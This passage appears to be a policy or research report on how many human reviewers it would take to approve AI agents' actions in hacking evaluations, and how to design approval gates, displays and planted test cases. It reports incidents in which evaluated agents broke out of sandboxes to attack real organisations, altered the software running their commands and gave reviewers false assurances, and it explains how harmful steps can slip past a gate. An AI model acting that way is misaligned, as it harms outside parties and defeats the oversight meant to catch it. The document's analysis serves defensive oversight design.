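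The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the same actions into two and a half days, which would mean one every 12 seconds and 2.4 seats. That period is too short, because it roughly covers the time from the first malicious upload to Hugging Face until the end, while the count also includes the previous two days, when the agents were setting up a base on other companies' servers.

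Staffing for the average would also have left too few reviewers on the busiest day. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 1,135 actions on 10 July, which would have needed less than half a seat. It lists 7,677 on 11 July, the day the agents broke in, which would have needed 2.7 seats.

An estimate of three seats greatly understates the task, because investigators picked out these 17,600 actions after the attack. When OpenAI started its runs, nobody knew which of tens of thousands of agents would attack anyone, and only about 700 did. If there were 20,000 agents and each took 300 actions, reviewers would have faced six million requests, about 340 for every action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. They would have needed about 460 seats over the same four and a half days.

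The attack would also have been slow to review. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so a reviewer would have read many failed actions for each one that mattered. The agents also split up and encrypted much of the code they sent, and Hugging Face used a language model to decipher it. A reviewer with 30 seconds would have had to refuse such a command or approve it without knowing what it contained. According to noze, reconstructing the attack by hand was impractical even afterwards, when no agent was waiting for an answer.

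### Waiting for a decision

Approval takes up reviewers' time and slows each run. If each of 300 actions waits 30 seconds for approval, the run takes two and a half hours longer, even if a reviewer is always free.

That is a long time for an agent. The averages that Wang and colleagues report work out to 11 to 29 seconds per call for the seven models, including the time to run commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 375 calls and 70 minutes per task, so a 30-second wait at each call would have added more than three hours. ExploitGym gives an agent two hours per task, and GPT-5.5's successful runs averaged 257 calls. The waits alone would have taken 128 minutes, so a typical successful run would have failed.

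Testers can avoid this distortion by stopping the clock during each wait. They can also limit the number of actions instead of the time, as Lee and Brumley do. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because a model is at a disadvantage when its provider's service is slow. A slow reviewer would have the same effect.

Other time limits may keep running while an agent waits for approval. One of the agents in Anthropic's incidents was attacking a machine that the environment shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent discovered at its 486th action that the machine was gone, and its search for a replacement led to the break-in. Approval at 30 seconds per action would have added four hours to those first 486 actions, so the agent would have completed less of the task before losing its target. Testers who add approval need to extend every such limit, or they may create the kind of impossible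 task that leads agents to look for a way out.

So far these figures assume that a reviewer is free whenever a request arrives. In practice requests come in bunches, and some decisions take longer than others, so a queue forms. For one reviewer who takes requests in order, the standard formula is:

**average time from request to decision = average decision time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)**

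The formula assumes that runs start at random times and that decision times vary widely around their average. If a decision takes 30 seconds on average, a reviewer who is busy half the time answers a request in one minute on average. The average rises to five minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to 50 minutes at 99%.

In the evaluation with 20 runs, one seat has 50 hours of work in 60 hours, so the reviewer is busy 83% of the time. The average request takes three minutes, including two and a half in the queue, so the 300 requests in each run add 15 hours to it. A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the average to 36 seconds and the added time to three hours. An evaluation that has only enough work for one seat should therefore have two.

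The 125 seats in the example evaluation have the same problem, because the reviewers would be busy all the time and the queue would tend to keep growing. A large pool needs proportionately less spare capacity than a single reviewer, and 136 seats would bring the average wait for a free reviewer below one second, by the standard formula for a shared queue. But in a shared queue each request goes to whoever is free, so reviewers see isolated commands from many runs and would have little chance of noticing that an agent had taken hundreds of actions to try to obtain an email account.

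Testers could instead assign one reviewer to each run in progress. If the agent takes 20 seconds over each action and the reviewer takes 30, a run lasts just over four hours, and the reviewer is idle for 40% of that time. The example evaluation would then need about 208 seats. This arrangement takes more seats, but each reviewer can follow a whole run within one shift, and no action waits in a queue. Anthropic's incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours even without approval, so the longest would still have needed several reviewers in turn.

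### More reviewers, more time or fewer runs

A large AI company could afford the reviewers. At an assumed $100 an hour, 7,500 hours of review would cost $750,000. Review would cost much more than running the agents. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, and approving its 375 calls would cost about $310. But the companies that test the most powerful models spend far more than $750,000 on developing them.

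Finding the people is harder. The company would need 500 people who can tell a legitimate attack on a simulated network from an attack on a real one, available for two and a half days at short notice, and it would need them repeatedly. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts in July covered 141,006 runs. At 300 actions per run, approving every action would have taken about 350,000 hours, or nearly 200 people working full time for a year. Doubling the number of trained reviewers is also harder than doubling the number of agents, which testers can do by changing a setting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that activity compounds with the number of agents, while human review does not keep pace.

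A longer schedule requires fewer reviewers, but the work still takes 7,500 hours. Thirty people, each reviewing for six hours a day, would need 42 working days, or more than eight weeks. A regulator could insist on a slower turnaround than Irregular's two or three days, and eight weeks might be acceptable for a single test before a major release. A test that long would be much less useful during development, because the developers would probably have changed the model before the results arrived.

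Reviewers could also save time by approving several actions at once. Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, nearly three actions each. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each cluster, the example evaluation would need about 45 seats instead of 125. But Hugging Face formed its clusters after the attack, when it could see which actions belonged together. An agent usually chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one, so a reviewer who approved several actions in advance would be approving a plan that the agent might not follow.

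Cutting the number of runs is the most reliable way to make the work manageable, but it makes the evaluation less informative. If a model does something dangerous in one run in 100, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in 20 runs. In 3,000 runs, testers would expect to see it about 30 times. At the rate Irregular reports for incidents in its environment, even 3,000 runs would have at most about a one in four chance of containing one. An evaluation small enough for people to approve every action can measure what an agent does often, but it will usually miss rare behaviour of the kind that caused those incidents.

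## How reliably people judge long streams of requests

The staffing estimates so far assume that a reviewer who reads a harmful request will refuse it. The maintainer in AISI's evaluation did refuse the malicious code, but was judging a single proposal for a project they knew well. Each of the 125 seats in the example evaluation would receive 7,200 requests in 60 hours, nearly all of them harmless.

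Nobody appears to have published a test of an approval desk on that scale. The nearest evidence comes from security analysts who sort alarms, from laboratory experiments on watching and searching, and from people who approve agents' actions on a computer.

### Security analysts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Software raises alarms, and analysts decide which ones matter. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who do this work and interviewed 21 at seven centres, most of them in Britain.

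Nine of the 20 received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Some, in large companies with fewer than 20 analysts, received more than 100,000, or over 5,000 per analyst. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request decides 720 in a six-hour day. Analysts cope with the larger number because software combines related alerts into a single alarm and ranks the alarms, so they never open most of the alerts. One analyst said that when a badly written rule fires constantly, nobody has time to review everything it produces.

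The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of how many alarms are false. Other estimates varied widely. One person found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts they investigated, and another in 50 of every 200. Many of the "false" alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the software correctly detected the activity its rule described but the activity was legitimate.

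Agent evaluations produce many benign triggers, or alerts set off by legitimate activity, because the task is often to scan a network or steal a password. To recognise them, an analyst has to know the environment and any recent changes to it. One team investigated a large amount of unusual traffic and found that it came from a new security tool, which colleagues had installed without telling them.

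People can also fail to act on a correct alarm that a colleague passes to them. In 2013 attackers stole credit card data from the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, newly installed software detected the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who took no action. OpenAI's staff made a similar decision on 27 June.

Fear of blame can lead analysts to raise too many alarms. Several who worked for outside customers said they did this because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Incentives would also affect reviewers at an approval desk, who will probably approve more requests if managers complain about stalled runs but never about bad approvals.

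These interviews describe the work well but can't show how many attacks analysts miss. The sample is small, managers helped recruit it, and the analysts reported the figures themselves.

### Long watches and rare targets

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people miss targets, because the experimenter knows where the targets are. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of such experiments, which Norman Mackworth began in the 1940s. In the test named after him, people watch a pointer move around a dial and report the rare occasions when it takes a double step. Mackworth found that people detected clearly fewer double steps after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

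Researchers still disagree about what declines when observers tire. Observers may become less able to tell a target from everything else (a loss of sensitivity), demand more evidence before they report a target (a change of criterion), or stop looking for a while. The difference matters for people approving agents' actions, because planting test cases among the requests might correct a reviewer's criterion but would do little for a reviewer who has stopped reading.

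People's accuracy does not always decline during a long task. In an experiment from *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to hold back a response when a particular signal appeared. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of trials in a demanding version of the task, but stayed at about 65% in an easier version.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in simulated baggage checks by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% when half of the images contained a target to 30% when 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity is only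 one possible cause.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, collected 29 publications on the subject. They explain that the effect is mainly a change in criterion, where people who expect to find nothing need stronger evidence before they report something. Feedback can make this worse. In an experiment on road hazards, people missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Nearly every correct answer was "nothing there", so they learned from the feedback to expect nothing.

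Reviewers of AI agents' actions would rarely learn that they had approved a harmful one, which might protect them from this effect. But a reviewer who approves thousands of requests and hears of no trouble may treat that as feedback.

Harmful actions in an evaluation would also be much rarer than the targets in these experiments. The studies that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets in at least 1% of trials. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each was a single command and each run had 300 actions, that is about one action in 1,900, or 0.05%. The rate was far lower in Irregular's simulations. The miss rate could be well above 30% at such low rates, but the laboratory experiments did not test targets that rare.

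### Trusting the agent's account

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that automation bias makes these problems worse. People agree with a system's suggestion more often if they see it before forming their own view, and an approval request always shows them the agent's choice first.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that used a web browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got 16 of 31 tasks wrong. One participant believed a log entry saying the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. In a second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

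The agents made these mistakes by accident. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 303 people agents that had secretly been compromised, and only 8.6% of the people noticed.

### From alarms and images to approvals

If a reviewer ignores an approval request, the agent stops and the run falls behind schedule, whereas an analyst can ignore an alarm without interrupting the company's business. Overloaded reviewers therefore have a reason to approve requests without reading them, which could produce a complete record of decisions that nobody thought about.

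*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while an image in a screening clinic stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An approval request also stays open until the reviewer responds, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds has not yet missed anything. The experiments on rare targets therefore resemble approvals more closely than Mackworth's clock does.

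Even studies of X-ray screening and alarm monitoring may make the task look too easy. A gun in an X-ray image is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, but the harm in a routine-looking command may lie in a file the agent wrote earlier. Alarms come from software that has already picked out something unusual, whereas people approving an agent's actions also receive routine requests, such as directory listings.

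### What acceptance rates mean

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for permission before running commands by default. On most subscription plans, the default is now for an automated check to make these decisions. Anthropic's announcement of the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

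An approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove that reviewers are careless. If 900 of the 900,000 actions in the example evaluation were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all the actions. A reviewer who approved 97% would refuse about nine actions in every run, most of them needlessly. The figure for plans suggests that users read them, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different design.

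Many users had already stopped answering requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some of those users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

A change in acceptance over time is more informative, though still not conclusive. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for open-source projects, a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42% in the latest tenth. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code and asked for changes half as often.

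Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation for the rise in approvals, though reviewers may also have learned that the code was good. The companies behind the agents updated them during the period, and the study had no direct measure of the code's quality. However, if better agents had caused the rise, it should have followed the date, and it followed reviewers' experience more closely. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 in the later half, probably because requests sat in a queue. *Beyond Lexical Metrics (2026)* tested a similar idea and found a change in behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of the reviews.

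Distinguishing justified trust from carelessness requires knowing which requests were harmful. The useful measure is how much less often a reviewer approves harmful requests than harmless ones. A reviewer who approves 97% of both only adds delay, while one who approves 97% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones is doing the job well. Decision times also help, because nobody can read a 100-word script in two seconds. Asking reviewers whether they were paying attention is less useful. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me (2026)* found that participants were often unaware of their lapses in overseeing agents.

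### Experiments with harmful requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code on projects set up for the study and answered its permission requests. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the request.

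The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 30 seconds per request, 50 requests take 25 minutes, close to the half hour after which Mackworth saw attention decline. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

A trained approval desk may well do better than these testers. Nobody had told them to look for dangerous commands, and they had nothing of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so comparing early requests with late ones means comparing different people, and those with longer sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and the harmful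 steps in the July incidents were often much harder to recognise.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or deny each action allowed 40% of the overreaching actions and 94% of the necessary ones.

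Part of the 40% reflects disagreement about what counts as harm. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would welcome. Without that action, the figure falls to 32%.

Fatigue can't explain much of the result, because people took less than two and a half minutes to make all 18 decisions. Showing people fewer requests didn't make their decisions more careful either. In another group, a model automatically allowed eight of the actions and showed people only the remaining ten, including all seven that went too far. People in this group approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

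In the third experiment of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests and 92% of the harmless ones. Better displays considerably reduced approval of the harmful requests.

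The table puts the three experiments side by side. The decision time for non-programmers is a mean, and the times for volunteers are medians.

| Reviewers | Harmful requests in the stream | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional testers using a coding agent | One per session | 86% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Non-programmers approving every action | 7 of 18 | 40% | 94% | 8 seconds |
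| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | Half | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Volunteers with the best display | Half | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People missed the most where harmful requests were rarest, as expected from the research on rare targets. But the tasks, the people and the kinds of harm also differed, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the difference was due to rarity. People approved many harmful requests even when such requests were common and the session was short.

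A high miss rate for single actions matters less if an attack takes many steps. If a reviewer has a 13.6% chance of refusing each harmful action, and each decision is independent, the chance of refusing at least one is 52% after five actions and 77% after ten. At the 5% refusal rate for late requests, those chances fall to 23% and 40%. Since many of the summer's attacks took dozens of steps, this cumulative chance of refusal is an argument for per-action approval.

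The calculation is probably too favourable, though, because a reviewer who has accepted an agent's explanation for one strange step is more likely to accept it for the next. If different reviewers worked from a shared queue, their decisions would be more independent, but they would know less about the run. One refusal also may not end an attack, because the agent can try another route unless the reviewer recognises what it is doing and stops the run.

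### Breaks and shorter shifts

The simplest remedy is to let reviewers rest. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, interrupting people for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in their attention. The same schedule would require about 10% more reviewers. Alternating half an hour of review with half an hour of rest would be safer but would double the staff of the example evaluation from 500 people to 1,000.

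Rest can only restore the attention a reviewer started with. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, so reviewers who were no better than those testers would miss most dangerous commands even if they were always fresh. Shorter shifts also cause more handovers mid-run.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check the work of anyone who has approved many requests in a row. The second measure takes little effort, but where nearly all requests are harmless, every reviewer would have long runs of approvals and so would need checking.

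### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries already test their screeners during normal work. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the screener immediately learns that it was a test. Managers use the results to identify screeners who need more training.

Such tests may also reduce misses directly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for the letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the experimenters added 50 displays that contained a T, and revealed it after each answer, the students found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. The number of false alarms hardly changed, although an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues had found an increase. Other remedies have done worse. For example,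 making people wait before they answered did not remove the effect of rarity, so delaying the "approve" button may not solve the problem for reviewers either.

The benefit was limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Students who had to look for both T and O improved most on the letter that the experimenters planted more often. Evaluators can plant requests that resemble past incidents, such as publishing a package or writing to a stranger, but reviewers who train on those might not get better at noticing messages hidden in the directory names of a package server.

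Planting test cases at the same rate as Becker and colleagues would add 180,000 requests to the example evaluation and raise the number of seats from 125 to 150. Testers who only wanted to measure the desk's detection rate could plant far fewer, since a hundred would be enough to distinguish a desk that catches 14% from one that catches 90%. A desk that caught all 100 could still be missing up to about 3% of similar actions and an unknown share of dissimilar ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems (2026)* argues that evaluators of human oversight should measure detection, time and recovery, not just check that an approval button exists. Planted cases are the most direct way to measure detection, and an evaluator who relies on human approval should be able to provide the results.

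In these tests, reviewers should see only altered text, as in Anthropic's experiment, so that a mistaken approval does no harm. They should also learn whether they caught the planted cases. In an 18-minute experiment reported in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people's ability to detect targets declined by about 1.1 standard deviations without regular feedback and by 0.4 with it. Feedback can increase misses of rare targets, but reviewers who regularly hear about planted cases they missed learn that harmful requests do occur.

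### A second reviewer

If two people judge every request independently and either can refuse it, a harmful action goes through only if both miss it. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of harmful actions would together catch 25%, while two who each catch 70% would catch 91%, so the second reviewer adds more in the latter case.

Real pairs would do worse than this, because a command that looks harmless to one person will often look harmless to another. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence from visual search as inconclusive, because a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity in one study but not in another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each image.

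Having two reviewers check every action would double the staffing in the example evaluation to 250 seats and cause more needless refusals. If either reviewer can block an action and each independently refuses 3% of harmless ones, a run of 300 harmless actions would have about 18 refusals instead of nine. Some of these would force a capable agent to use a worse approach, so the evaluation would underestimate what the agent can do. A second reviewer makes more sense for the few actions that would be hard to undo.

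### Better displays and independent context

Most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)*. Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers see more. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

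Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The ordinary prompt briefly described the action, and volunteers who saw it approved 55% of harmful requests. The second display added the exact details of the command, and the share fell to 43%. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, which reduced the share to 33%. The share fell to 24% with the fourth display, which contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around a single statement of the consequence: the agent built this attachment from raw invoices and is about to send it to the auditor.

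Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last step, from 33% to 24%, could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each display. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 with the final display and seven of 30 with the log. People also refused more harmless requests with the better displays, 14% with the final display compared with 8% with the ordinary prompt.

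Better displays take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the statement of consequences. At those speeds, the example evaluation would need 68, 161 and 139 seats respectively. The assumption of 30 seconds is therefore roughly right for a reviewer with a good display and a workflow of up to 12 steps, but nobody has shown that it holds for runs of 300 steps.

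A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the original display that the agent was right.

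The source of the information matters as much as its arrangement. Hossain and colleagues used separate software, rather than the agent's own account, to record which files the agent read, what it wrote from them and where it proposed to send the result. This protects reviewers from an agent like the one in the PyPI run, which would have mistakenly assured them that everything was simulated. The recording software has to run outside the sandbox, because some of OpenAI's agents altered the software that ran their commands. It can also make mistakes. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software failed to identify 13 of 120 violations. It reported six of those as uncertain, but a reviewer who trusted it would probably have approved the other seven.

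For an agent evaluation, the most useful independent facts would be who owns the address the agent wants to contact, whether that address belongs to the simulated network, and what the task allows. Testers should take the first two from the live network rather than their own plans, because a display based on a mistaken plan would show the reviewer the same mistake.

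## Choosing the actions that wait for a person

A detailed display helps reviewers only if they have time to read it. An approval gate gives them that time by holding only a small share of an agent's actions for review, so safety depends on the rule for choosing which actions to hold.

### Sorting the actions

Testers begin by listing what an agent can do in the sandbox. The list has to describe effects as well as tools, because an agent can use the same command line to list files, attack a server or send an email. AISI's *Tool Approval*, the guide to the approval feature in Inspect, explains how to write rules that depend on the tool and the details of the request. One example in the guide sends every shell and Python command to a person, who in a hacking test would have to review nearly everything the agent does.

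Testers then ask four questions about each kind of action. Does it reach outside the sandbox? Would it be hard to undo? Could it affect people or organisations that are not part of the test? Would it give the agent access that the task does not require? If the answer to all four is no, software can let the action through.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules in a fixed order. Software first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of harmless ones, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore reaches a reviewer. The table shows how testers might sort the actions in a task like the web shop.

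| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or editing files in the agent's working folder | Allow | Testers can discard the sandbox afterwards |
| Scanning or attacking an address in the simulated network | Allow | The task requires it |
| Downloading a tool from an outside site | Hold | It reaches outside the sandbox |
| Logging in or sending data to an outside address | Hold | It could affect a real organisation |
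| Creating an account, writing to a stranger or publishing a package | Refuse | It affects outsiders and may be impossible to undo |
| Changing the approval rules, the logs or the software that runs commands | Refuse | It could free the agent from oversight |

A simpler rule would let an agent read anything and hold any action that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared this kind of rule with one based on how easily people can reverse an action. They sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and applied both rules to the records of 2,158 runs. In 29 runs, they could trace an attack to a particular action. The reversibility rule would have held that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler rule in 18. The reversibility rule would also have required nine additional approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. With so few attacks, its true miss rate could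 be as high as 10%.

Sorting actions also takes judgment. Only 75 of the 148 ratings by a reviewer with AI assistance matched those Waghmare and Sufi had assigned. Even reading a web page can do harm, because an agent can send a stolen password to a stranger by putting it in the page's address.

The same action can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which AI agents help scientists run computations, agents may edit files in the user's project without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder because such a change could alter their own permissions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft web-browsing agent that, in unclear cases, has a model decide whether to involve a person and instructs the model to involve one when unsure.

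### When nobody answers

A 60-hour evaluation runs through at least two nights, and some requests will arrive when every reviewer is busy or away. The safe choice is for the software to refuse any request that goes unanswered for a set time, such as ten minutes. If it approved those requests instead, an agent could do anything by waiting, and if it waited indefinitely, runs would stall.

Inspect already refuses any request that no rule covers or that its software fails to display properly. Testers can add a time limit for responses by writing their own approval code. They should record unanswered requests separately from those a person refused. Otherwise, requests that go unanswered overnight because no reviewer is available will look like bad behaviour by the agents.

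An agent may try again after a refusal. For agents that run their own commands instead of leaving that to Inspect, AISI end the run after three rejected responses in a row. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar limit for its coding agent, which stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in total and asks the user what to do. If there is no user to ask, the session ends. The limit on the total matters because an agent could avoid three refusals in a row by making harmless requests in between.

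### Reviewer hours in the example evaluation

If the gate holds 1% of the 900,000 actions in the example evaluation, reviewers must make 9,000 decisions. At two minutes each, four times the 30 seconds assumed for per-action approval, the work takes 300 hours, or five seats. If the gate holds 0.1%, the work takes 30 hours, or half a seat.

Measurements of agents in ordinary use give some idea of what share of actions a rule would hold for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by coding agents at OpenAI, of which 720 (7.2%) required access beyond the sandbox. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents as irreversible. The table applies both shares to the example evaluation.

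| What the gate holds | Share held | Decisions | Hours at 2 minutes | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that leave the sandbox, at OpenAI's rate | 7.2% | 64,800 | 2,160 | 36 |
| Assumed share | 1% | 9,000 | 300 | 5 |
| Irreversible actions, at the rate among Anthropic's customers | 0.8% | 7,200 | 240 | 4 |
| Assumed share | 0.1% | 900 | 30 | 0.5 |

At these rates, a gate that holds everything leaving the sandbox needs nine times as many reviewers as one that holds only irreversible actions. Neither rate comes from a hacking test. In a sealed sandbox, agents would have almost no legitimate reason to contact an outside address, so the share of actions held could be far below 0.1%. With open internet access, it could exceed 7%.

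With five reviewers on duty, 300 hours of work would leave no slack. A sixth would cut the average wait for a free reviewer to about 70 seconds, and a seventh would cut it to about 20, according to the standard formula for a shared queue. With seven, the three actions held for approval in an average run would add seven minutes to the run, compared with two and a half hours if every action needed approval.

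A gate also makes harmful requests more common among those reviewers see. At the rate AISI observed in July, 900,000 actions would include about 470 harmful ones. If the gate held all the harmful ones, they would make up 5% of the reviewers' requests instead of 0.05%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But this may not improve reviewers' decisions, because Yan found no improvement when software filtered out many of the harmless requests.

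### What the reviewer should see

In two minutes, a reviewer can check exactly what action the agent proposes, where it would take effect and whether the task permits it.

An action under review should include the contents of any script it would run. Anthropic gives this instruction to the AI model that checks requests in Claude Code, and the same rule would suit human reviewers. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the model has to assess the program, and it assesses several commands joined together as a single action.

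Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one could leak secrets. Anthropic therefore had its software look up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the model decides.

Testers can show reviewers the permitted scope by giving them the same list the agent gets. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt.

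All this information should come from system records, without the agent's explanation. Anthropic removes Claude's messages and the results of its actions before the checking model reads a request, so that Claude cannot persuade the model to approve the request. When Anthropic left this material in, the model performed worse on cases where Claude had overstepped. When Anthropic removed the user's instructions as well, the model missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic tested a model rather than people, but the PyPI run suggests that human reviewers need the same protection.

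Reviewers also need to distrust claims of permission. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to execute an action, ask a person or refuse. Its AI reviewer must treat phrases such as "pre-approved" as a sign of attack when they accompany credential theft or tampering with audit records.

The approved action must also be the one that runs. Inspect ensures this for commands it carries out itself. For agents that run their own commands, a recorded approval shows only that Inspect permitted the command. This is a serious gap if agents can alter the software that runs their commands, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

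### How harmful actions get past the gate

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. In the PyPI run, for example, the agent signed up for an email address to prepare for an attack. Testers can make the rules depend on earlier events, so that once an agent has tried to open an outside account, the gate holds all its later requests to outside addresses. The record of earlier events has to cover other runs too, because some of AISI's agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Anthropic classified each action separately and could not see how actions combined, so some of the 99.2% of actions that appeared reversible may have been steps toward something irreversible.

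Some tools are far more powerful than they look. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI let their agents run any command beginning with "python", which lets the agents run almost any program. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another agent without restrictions. OpenAI's package server was also more powerful than it looked. Built-in labels are an unreliable guide to a tool's powers, and they differed from Waghmare and Sufi's classification for 118 of 481 tools.

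An agent can also put many actions inside one script. AISI warn that when OpenAI's Codex agent does this, the approval rules cover the command that starts the script but not the tools the script then calls. Inspect blocks those calls unless testers choose to let them run unreviewed.

The effects of an action can change after it is approved. A reviewer might approve a download from an address whose contents change an hour later, or a scheduled job that runs overnight. Waghmare and Sufi found in experiments with files and databases that recovery depended on what the software had saved and what had changed since. An action that testers could have undone at the time of approval may therefore be permanent by the time they notice a problem. Each approval should cover one exact action and be valid only once. Reviewers should be especially wary of scheduled jobs and new login keys.

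Reviewers with a long queue will want to approve requests in bulk, but they may miss that one of fifty similar requests has a different destination. Testers can disable bulk approval, and pause some runs when the queue grows.

### Effects on the evaluation's result

A refusal can help an agent solve its task. The AI reviewer described by Trębacz and colleagues explained its refusals, and the agents then found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. This is useful in a product but amounts to coaching in an evaluation. An agent could propose several approaches and learn from the answers which ones the testers consider legitimate.

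Testers can limit such hints by giving every refused agent the same short message saying that the action is outside the task's scope. The message reveals little if the prompt already states the scope. A fake connection error would hide the reviewer's involvement, but it would mislead the agent about its environment. A similar misunderstanding contributed to the attacks from Irregular's environment.

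Needless refusals are much less common with a gate than with per-action approval. If reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of harmless requests and each run has three held actions, about 9% of runs will have a needless refusal. Under per-action approval, the average run would have nine needless refusals. Testers can report the results of affected runs separately and stop the clock while an agent waits.

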